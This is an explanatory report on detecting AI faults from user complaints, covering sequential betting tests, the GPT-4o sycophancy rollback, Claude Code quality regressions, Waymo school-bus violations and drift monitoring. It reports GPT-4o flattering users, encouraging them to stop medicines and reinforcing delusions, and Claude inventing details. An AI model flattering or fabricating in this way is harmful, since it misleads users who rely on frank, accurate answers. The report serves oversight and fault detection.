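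Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them from one group, and the bank wrongly refuses 400 applicants overall. It receives 200 reports, or one for every two wrongful refusals. The group sends 35 of these, so 10% of the applicants send 17.5% of the reports. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is 1.25 times the average, or 0.625 reports per wrongful refusal, its 35 reports correspond to 56 wrongful refusals. The bank has then wrongly refused 5.6% of the group's applicants, which is 1.4 times the overall rate of 4%.

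The administrator has to assume a value for b, because it can't be determined from the reports. If the group's ratio might be twice the average, the same evidence gives a lower limit of 0.875, so the group could be suffering less harm than average.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues also derive a lower limit for the group's actual rate of harm. Let t be how often harmed members of the group report, and f how often unharmed members report, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. If t is larger than f, the rate of harm is at least (β − f)/(t − f). With β = 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, at least half of the group has suffered harm. But this limit depends heavily on t. When harm is rare and most people never report anything, a harmed person could easily be 100 times as likely to report as the average person, which would reduce the limit to about 0.5%.

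### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who waits a year before analysing them leaves people exposed to the fault. Checking after each report can reveal the fault sooner, but it makes a false alarm more likely. An ordinary test keeps its 5% false alarm rate only if the administrator fixes the number of reports in advance and checks once. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and unlimited checks will eventually produce one. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the same point about deployed machine learning systems, whose operators may stop and examine the data at any time.

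Dai, Gradu and colleagues avoid this with a test based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from the group in question. After the report, the test multiplies the gambler's money by:

1 + λ × (1 − βp) if the report came from the group

1 − λ × βp if it did not

Here λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. For a group with 10% of the population and β = 2, βp is 0.2. With λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler should expect to break even, or to lose money if the group's true share of reports is lower.

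A large profit is therefore evidence that the group's share is above 20%. By Ville's inequality, if the true share is 20% or less, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. An administrator who accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm sets α to 0.1 and raises the alarm at $10. This limit holds over the entire series of reports, however often the administrator checks, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid.

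The size of the bet, λ, affects only how quickly the test finds a real problem, as long as the test sets λ before the next report arrives. λ starts at zero, then rises after reports from the group and falls after others. In the example above, a first report from the group leaves the money at $1 but raises λ to its maximum of 1. If the next report comes from outside the group, the money falls to $0.80 and λ drops to about 0.67.

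An administrator usually wants to test many groups at once, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The paper uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of groups. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the gambler must reach $290 instead of $10. Because winnings multiply, the number of reports needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. If half of all reports came from the group in the example and λ stayed at 1, it would take about 13 reports on average to reach $10, 31 to reach $290, and 39 to reach the $1,150 needed for 115 groups.

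A small group can wait much longer than a large one for an alarm, even when it suffers just as much. Suppose two groups each send three times their share of reports, and the administrator tests 29 groups at β = 2. With the best fixed bet, the test needs roughly 200 reports in total to flag a group with 10% of the population, but about 2,600 for a group with 1%. The number of reports from the group itself differs less, at around 60 and 77.

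### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, doctors noticed that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later studies showed that young men were at highest risk. Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived, to see how soon their tests would have identified this group.

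They used 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, and set α to 0.1. To choose β, they started from their formula for the rate of harm and treated any harm as unacceptable. This meant β only had to exceed f, the relative rate of mistaken reports. They assumed f was at most 2 for every group.

The researchers compared the betting-style test with two simpler tests, which count the reports from each group and raise an alarm when the count exceeds its expected limit by a wide enough margin. The cautious version's guarantee holds for any number of reports. The quick version uses a narrower margin with only an approximate guarantee, so they allowed no alarms from it before the 25th report. The table shows how many reports each test needed to flag men aged 18 to 29, and the date in 2021 when it did.

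| β | Betting-style test | Cautious counting test | Quick counting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 (March 23) | 69 (March 28) | 34 (February 22) |
| 2.5 | 69 (March 28) | 74 (March 31) | 49 (March 10) |
| 3.0 | 80 (April 5) | 111 (April 20) | 70 (March 30) |

At β = 2, the betting-style test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, 2021, after 241 reports. Most of that group were not yet eligible, because US regulators only authorised vaccination for ages 12 to 15 that month. By the end of August, VAERS had received 1,991 reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, so the test needed only a small part of the evidence that later researchers used.

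The replay has the advantage of hindsight. The researchers already knew which condition to examine, although they suggest that the early case studies would have pointed an administrator to it. Searching 1,000 conditions in 29 groups would raise the threshold from $290 to $290,000. Because winnings multiply, reaching the higher threshold would take only about 2.2 times as many reports.

The alarm also doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the illness. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they might have been over-represented anyway. Researchers still had to compare reported cases with the number expected in each age group, and they found that reports were well above the expected level in several groups, including young men.

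### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment is closer to the problem of finding discrimination by an algorithm. It uses 2019 US mortgage data in which journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in loan approvals, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues selected applications to three of the largest lenders and defined 115 groups by sex, race and age.

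The harm they looked for was the refusal of a loan to someone whose debts were low compared with their income. Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways:

- Healthier finances, more reports: refused applicants with healthy debt levels report 90% of the time, falling to 10% for those in the worst financial category.
- Everyone reports: all refused applicants complain.
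- Healthier finances, fewer reports: the percentages run the other way, so that most complaints come from people with weaker applications.

They put the reports in 100 random orders and measured how long each test took to flag its first group. These are the averages for the betting-style test, with the flagged group's true relative risk in brackets.

| β | Healthier finances, more reports | Everyone reports | Healthier finances, fewer reports |
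|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In every column, the first group to be flagged suffered this kind of refusal at least 1.65 times as often as average. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed to raise an alarm by between 11 and 26. In the slowest case, one of the 100 runs had no alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and repeating the test with higher values, which does not invalidate the guarantee.

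The tests raised alarms soonest when the reports were least reliable. People with weaker applications sent more reports, so groups with many such people quickly became over-represented. The quick counting test was especially vulnerable to this. At β = 1.6, where people with healthier finances sent fewer reports, it needed only 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. The betting-style test took 1,688 reports and found groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. The cautious counting test found similar groups but needed 4,668 reports.

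These results are better than the theory guarantees. When people with healthier finances reported less, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With b = 2.7, even an alarm at β = 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67. The betting-style test succeeded because the groups that reported most in this dataset also happened to have more refusals, which might not be true of another lender's data. Debt is also only one part of a mortgage application, so an alarm would justify an investigation but would not prove discrimination.

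### How the assumptions can fail

The test requires the administrator to know each group's share of the population. VAERS doesn't record how many people received a vaccine, so Dai, Gradu and colleagues took the shares from a CDC dataset. The dataset listed vaccinations by age and by sex, but not by both together, so they multiplied the age share by the sex share. This is accurate only if the proportion of men and women is the same at every age. If a group with 10% of the reports makes up 4% of the population but the administrator estimates 5%, q/p appears to be 2 when it is 2.5. An outside body studying a chatbot may have no good estimate, because the company holds the figures on who uses it.

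Differences in willingness to report can lead to a false conclusion even when every report is honest. Suppose residents of one district make up 20% of a bank's applicants and suffer unfair refusals exactly as often as everyone else. If a local charity's encouragement makes them twice as likely as other applicants to report, they will send about 33% of the reports, or 1.67 times their share of applicants. A test at β = 1.5 will eventually raise an alarm, and an administrator who assumes that b is at most 1.25 will conclude that residents suffer at least 20% more harm than average. Collecting more reports won't correct this error and will only make the alarm more certain.

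Dishonest reports can also hide a real problem. Suppose the same district does suffer more refusals, and sends 35 of the first 100 complaints. Someone who wants to protect the bank then submits 75 fake complaints in the names of people from other districts. The district's share of complaints falls to 35 out of 175, or 20%, which matches its share of the applicants. Dai, Raji and colleagues consider manipulation a serious concern and compare it to review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with ratings.

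The test also treats each report as an independent draw, so repeated reports from one person can count as if they came from different people. In the betting example with 29 groups, βp was 0.2 and the alarm was at $290. If one member of the group sends the first 11 reports, the first raises the bet to its maximum and each of the next ten multiplies the money by 1.8. That brings it to about $357, so the administrator gets an alarm about the whole group because of one person's complaints.

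Counting only one report per person would prevent this, but different people can still report the same event. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which gathered 185 reports through a survey, had separate questions for people describing what had happened to someone else. These questions can bring in cases of people who have died or who don't recognise that they are unwell, but a parent and a sibling might both describe the same case. Duplication also affects collections based on news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched one for chatbot incidents involving self-harm and found six accounts of individual cases in 2025, but only three separate cases remained after duplicates were removed.

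Reports can influence each other in less obvious ways, for example when a news story prompts dozens of people to describe similar experiences. Dai, Gradu and colleagues note that other sequential tests can relax the independence assumption, but the administrator then needs a realistic model of how the reports depend on each other. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied anytime-valid alarms to real streams of forecasts, which violated the assumptions behind the alarms' guarantee. One family of alarms went off in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running any such alarm on data with no known fault before relying on it, which would also be sensible for alarms based on user reports.

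### Applying the tests to posts about chatbots

Chatbots have no dedicated reporting scheme, so researchers have turned to social media. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for posts about harm from AI, and flagged roughly 575,000. The researchers sorted these into 12 broad categories and tracked how each changed over time. When they checked 50 of the flagged posts, only 70% were about harm from AI, and they relied on later sorting to remove the false matches.

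*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* by Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applies anytime-valid tests to 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software sorts the posts into topics, and a test for each chosen topic raises an alert if its share of posts grows more than 5% above its historical average. Because the tests compare each topic's current share with its past share, the researchers don't need to know who uses ChatGPT.

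They replayed the posts with α = 0.1 and watched for growth in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, which had begun to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The earliest alert came on October 29, 2024, more than five months later. OpenAI had already mentioned emotional reliance as a possible concern in an August document about the model, but the alert would still have come about six months before the company withdrew a GPT-4o update for being excessively flattering.

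The result depended on how the software sorted the posts into topics. When the topics were based only on the first 16 weeks of posts, the same test never raised an alert, probably because the early therapy topic matched later posts poorly. Someone also had to decide that therapy was worth watching. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at around the same time, but Dai, Garcia and colleagues doubt that anyone would have considered it important then.

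Prolific posters are less of a problem here than in the study of AI scribes. The forum posts came from 89,346 people, who averaged 1.53 posts each, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times. This doesn't rule out a campaign in which many people each post once.

More posts about a topic don't necessarily mean more harm, either. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life. A topic's share of posts can also be very different from its share of use. OpenAI estimated that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social or emotional issues. But when Dai, Garcia and colleagues examined complaints from the week after the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% involved emotional use. These users may have suffered more from the change or been more willing to post about it, and the posts alone aren't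 enough to tell these explanations apart.

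## Cases in which outsiders noticed before the developer

Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 left enough of a public record to work out when a fault began, who noticed it and how the company responded. Three involve chatbots or coding assistants, and most of what is known about their causes comes from the developers. The fourth involves driverless cars, and a school district and two federal agencies also documented it.

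### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe posts in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medicines or endorsed conspiracy theories. Some users had come across the behaviour in ordinary use, while others wrote deliberately odd or dangerous prompts to draw it out.

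OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. Staff spent the weekend watching how people used the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

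The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and general conversation, had mostly looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but in this case the user was often the person at risk. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance.

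OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. People inside the company had therefore noticed something before the public did, but users described the fault clearly and gave examples of how serious it could be.

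### How ratings can cause the fault that complaints reveal

User feedback was probably part of the cause. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

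Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's bar. A frank answer explains the risks, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6, but the signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total.

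The real weights are not public. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Several of the changes had looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that this was common. OpenAI described all this as an early assessment, and it published no experiment testing whether the sycophancy disappeared without the ratings signal.

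The A/B test had much the same weakness as the training. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. Users usually rate one answer at a time, as they read it. Someone who complains may have seen ChatGPT praise several bad ideas, or compared its answers with the ones other people got, and can explain what is wrong. An operator that trains on ratings therefore needs another way to check the result.

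Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early, which would bring in written complaints before a release instead of after it.

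### Three overlapping faults in Claude

The flattery seemed to affect everyone who used ChatGPT. When Anthropic's Claude models began to give worse answers in August 2025, most requests still worked normally, and the company took weeks to find out why. There were three separate faults:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers, often several in a row | From September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
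| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Error in choosing the next word | August 25–26 | The most likely word was sometimes missing from the options | September 4–12 |

The first fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for extremely long conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

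Once a server had answered a request, later messages in the same exchange usually went to the same server. One person could therefore get a series of poor answers while a colleague using the same model saw nothing wrong. People who used Claude through Google's cloud service had less to report, because the fault affected fewer than four in a million of their requests.

A workaround had hidden the third fault for months. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. The following August, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. The bug depended on conditions such as which operations ran just before it, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. An engineer who got a good answer from a user's prompt therefore could not conclude that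 the user was mistaken.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also varied by model and platform, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the rise with a seemingly routine server change made that day.

Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it meant that engineers often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong. They could learn of a problem from a complaint on social media and still not have the conversation they needed to reproduce it.

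User reports remained useful after Anthropic had found the bugs. On September 4 the company removed the faulty word-selection code from the Haiku 3.5 model. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and removed the code from that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there too, as a precaution.

The company said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. It also denied ever lowering quality when demand is high, a suspicion users raised again the following spring.

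### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic made three changes in the spring of 2026 that led users to complain about Claude Code. None altered the underlying model, and developers who used Claude directly through its API were unaffected. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

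The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long Claude reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Long periods of reasoning had made Claude Code appear frozen, and Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default. Anthropic had known from its tests that quality would fall, but it learned from users that they weren't willing to accept the loss.

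A programming error caused the second problem. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Some users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this by forcing the system to process text it could otherwise have reused.

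Staff had trouble reproducing this bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. When given enough of the surrounding code, the newer Opus 4.7 model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change, on April 16, was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what effect each had. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. If the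 drop meant three more failures in every hundred tasks, a programmer who gave Claude ten tasks a day would see about one extra failure every three days, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed part of the analysis, arguing that Claude had not reduced its reasoning and that Anthropic had only stopped showing all of it to users.

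The shift that Laurenzo described began in late February, before the first of the three changes, so those changes may not explain all of it. Cherny investigated another possible cause after a user supplied the IDs of five feedback reports. He wrote on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that he had read all five transcripts and that the user's effort setting was already high. Claude had invented details, such as a software version, in turns where it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic's final account of the three causes does not mention adaptive thinking.

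By the time that account appeared on April 23, many users were also angry about how the company had handled the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, was glad of the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (LeadDev, 2026) adds that users had assumed the problem was their own. That makes faults harder to detect, because people who blame themselves have little reason to send a report.

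Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open. Cherny said a pop-up message had told users about the lower effort setting, though many complained that the company had not made the change clear. The company also said it never intentionally degrades its models. The model had not changed, but Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly worse results from the product to make it faster. Many users suspected that the company's real aim was to save computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but said the faults had specific technical causes.

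In the same account, Anthropic said that users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more widely, and to release risky changes gradually.

### Driverless cars and school buses in Austin

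The last fault endangered schoolchildren rather than the system's users. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, including Austin and Atlanta. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait when a school bus has stopped for children with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

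Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and made the car drive on.

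On September 22, someone in Atlanta recorded a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. That same day, Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event that the company attributes to this fault. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from the press and opened an investigation on October 17. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report as evidence and no reports from the manufacturer. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

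Austin's school district began checking for violations by Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but its buses had cameras that filmed passing cars. The footage showed violations from the first week of classes in August, about a month before the first event that Waymo traces to its update. Either some of the violations had another cause, or the update caused problems earlier than Waymo realised.

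Waymo was also investigating. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and they found the fault. On October 30 the company decided to release a repair before its next regular update, and it installed the repair on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It is therefore not clear that outsiders noticed first. Their evidence became more important when they checked whether the repair had worked.

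Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on November 20, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district in a letter of November 5 that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the cars may not yet have received the repair, which took until November 17 to reach the whole fleet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travelled to and from school. The company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

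In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of November 24, Tanya Topka of NHTSA cited the district's 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided to issue one on December 2 and filed the notice eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo said the fault had caused no collisions.

The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning".

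At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Correcting the driving software alone could not have prevented this mistake, because the remote assistant was also part of the deployed system.

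Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo has argued that it is safer than human drivers around school buses, and pointed out that the district used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers each year. But human drivers met far more buses than Waymo's cars did, and in its statement the company gave only a rough national figure of thousands of encounters a week.

The NTSB then investigated another violation in Austin, on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Austin had recorded 19 of its violations by November 20, 2025, so the agency is presumably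 also counting incidents from other places or later months. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can break the law without receiving one, as happened in the event Waymo recorded on September 22.

### Which faults become public

These four cases cannot show how often outsiders notice faults before developers do. Suppose 100 faults are found in a company's software in a year. Its own staff find and quietly fix 95, and users find the other five, which the company has to explain in public. Someone who studied only the published explanations would conclude that users find every fault. There may also be faults that neither group has noticed, which nobody can count.

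Faults that leave good evidence are also more likely to appear among these cases. Austin's buses already had cameras that recorded every passing car, whether or not a driver complained. If Waymo's cars made a similar mistake near cyclists, few people would have a video of it. Users of Claude Code were often watching the program as it worked, but one user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that when Claude runs as part of an automated process, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

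Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that social media is better at exposing faults that are easy to share. ChatGPT's flattery seemed to affect all kinds of users, and almost anyone could produce a funny or alarming example that fitted in a screenshot. Likes and reposts then served, in effect, as a count of how many people had the same problem. This is unlikely to happen with a fault that affects a small group or that nobody can demonstrate in a short post.

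Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast the flattery with the severe mental health crises that people were describing on Reddit at about the same time. In these cases ChatGPT appeared to have reinforced users' delusions, often spiritual ones, over weeks of conversation. A single answer might look harmless, and the person most affected might not recognise that anything was wrong. The researchers speculate that the Reddit threads and magazine articles put less pressure on OpenAI because they told individual stories, which are weaker evidence of a pattern. They acknowledge that the delusions were also a harder problem to solve. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written soon after the rollback, concluded that the April update had made such cases much worse but had not started them. Many had begun weeks before the update, so restoring the previous version of GPT-4o could not have fully solved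 the problem.

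## Detecting drift in predictive models

People could see that ChatGPT was flattering them or that a Waymo car had passed a school bus. But faults in a predictive model, which outputs a score or a class, often show up only in the records of many cases, so operators compare recent records with earlier ones.

### Three ways the data can change

*Drifts Shifts and Instabilities to Quantify Scorecard Model Risk* (2025), a set of slides on credit models, lists three kinds of drift: in the inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, and in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. As a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to sort borrowers into three risk bands. In the year the bank built the model, 50% of borrowers were in the low-risk band, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high band. Their default rates were 2%, 5% and 15%, or 5.5% overall. Each cell in this table gives a band's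 share of borrowers, then its default rate.

| Risk band | Original year | Inputs change | Defaults double | Relation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50%, 2% | 40%, 2% | 48%, 4.2% | 50%, 2% |
| Medium | 30%, 5% | 30%, 5% | 30%, 10.1% | 30%, 10% |
| High | 20%, 15% | 30%, 15% | 22%, 27.3% | 20%, 15% |
| Overall default rate | 5.5% | 6.8% | 11% | 7% |

Data drift, which statisticians also call covariate shift, is a change in a model's inputs. For example, a bank may attract riskier borrowers, while borrowers in each risk band default as often as before. The model's predictions are still correct, including the rise in total defaults. But data drift causes errors if the new borrowers differ from the old ones in ways the model handles badly.

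Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs. In the table, defaults have doubled, but the mix of scores within each group, defaulters and borrowers who repay, is the same as before. The model now predicts only half as many defaults as occur. The odds of default have risen by the same factor, about 2.1, in every band, so a single correction would fix all the predictions.

In the last column, the mix of borrowers is the same as in the original year, but those in the medium band default twice as often, which is concept drift. Perhaps many of them have variable-rate loans and interest rates have risen. Applying the same correction to every borrower would not fix the predictions, because those for the other two bands are still right.

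Real changes often combine all three. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* uses the broader term "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes (how often each combination occurs).

### The monitoring loop

A typical monitoring process has six steps:

1. The operator chooses a reference window, such as the year of data it used to build the model.
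2. It collects a live window, such as the past month's applications.
3. Software calculates a statistic that measures how much the two windows differ.
4. If the statistic passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm.
5. Staff investigate whether the cause is a broken data feed, a real change in the population or chance.
6. They leave the model alone, recalibrate it, retrain it or withdraw it.

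Recalibration adjusts the model's outputs, for example by raising every predicted probability of default. Retraining uses newer data to change how the model weighs its inputs.

A reference window is a useful standard only if the model worked well during it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals commonly install tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without testing them on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of a widely used model from the software company Epic on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. With thresholds set this way, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied its threshold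 from elsewhere could miss many cases from the first day. If it then used its first month as the reference, later months might show no drift.

The operator also has to decide whether the reference window stays fixed. If the operator compares each month's applications only with the previous month's, a monthly rise of one percentage point in the share of high-risk borrowers will look small every time, although it adds up to 12 points in a year. A fixed reference would reveal that rise, but it can also set off alarms over ordinary seasonal changes.

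### The population stability index

Banks often measure data drift with the population stability index (PSI). For each band, the calculation uses the old share of borrowers and the new share:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

When the bank's inputs change from 50, 30 and 20% to 40, 30 and 30%, the terms are:

- low: (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.022
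- medium: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) = 0
- high: (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.041

The total is about 0.063. By custom, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean that the bank should rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these levels to a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index. The paper calls the levels arbitrary because they ignore the number of borrowers.

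When nothing has changed, the number of borrowers multiplied by the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With three bands and 100 borrowers, the PSI will exceed 0.06 by chance about one time in 20. With 10,000 borrowers, the equivalent threshold is 0.0006. A PSI of 0.063 is therefore weak evidence of a change with 100 borrowers but overwhelming evidence with 10,000.

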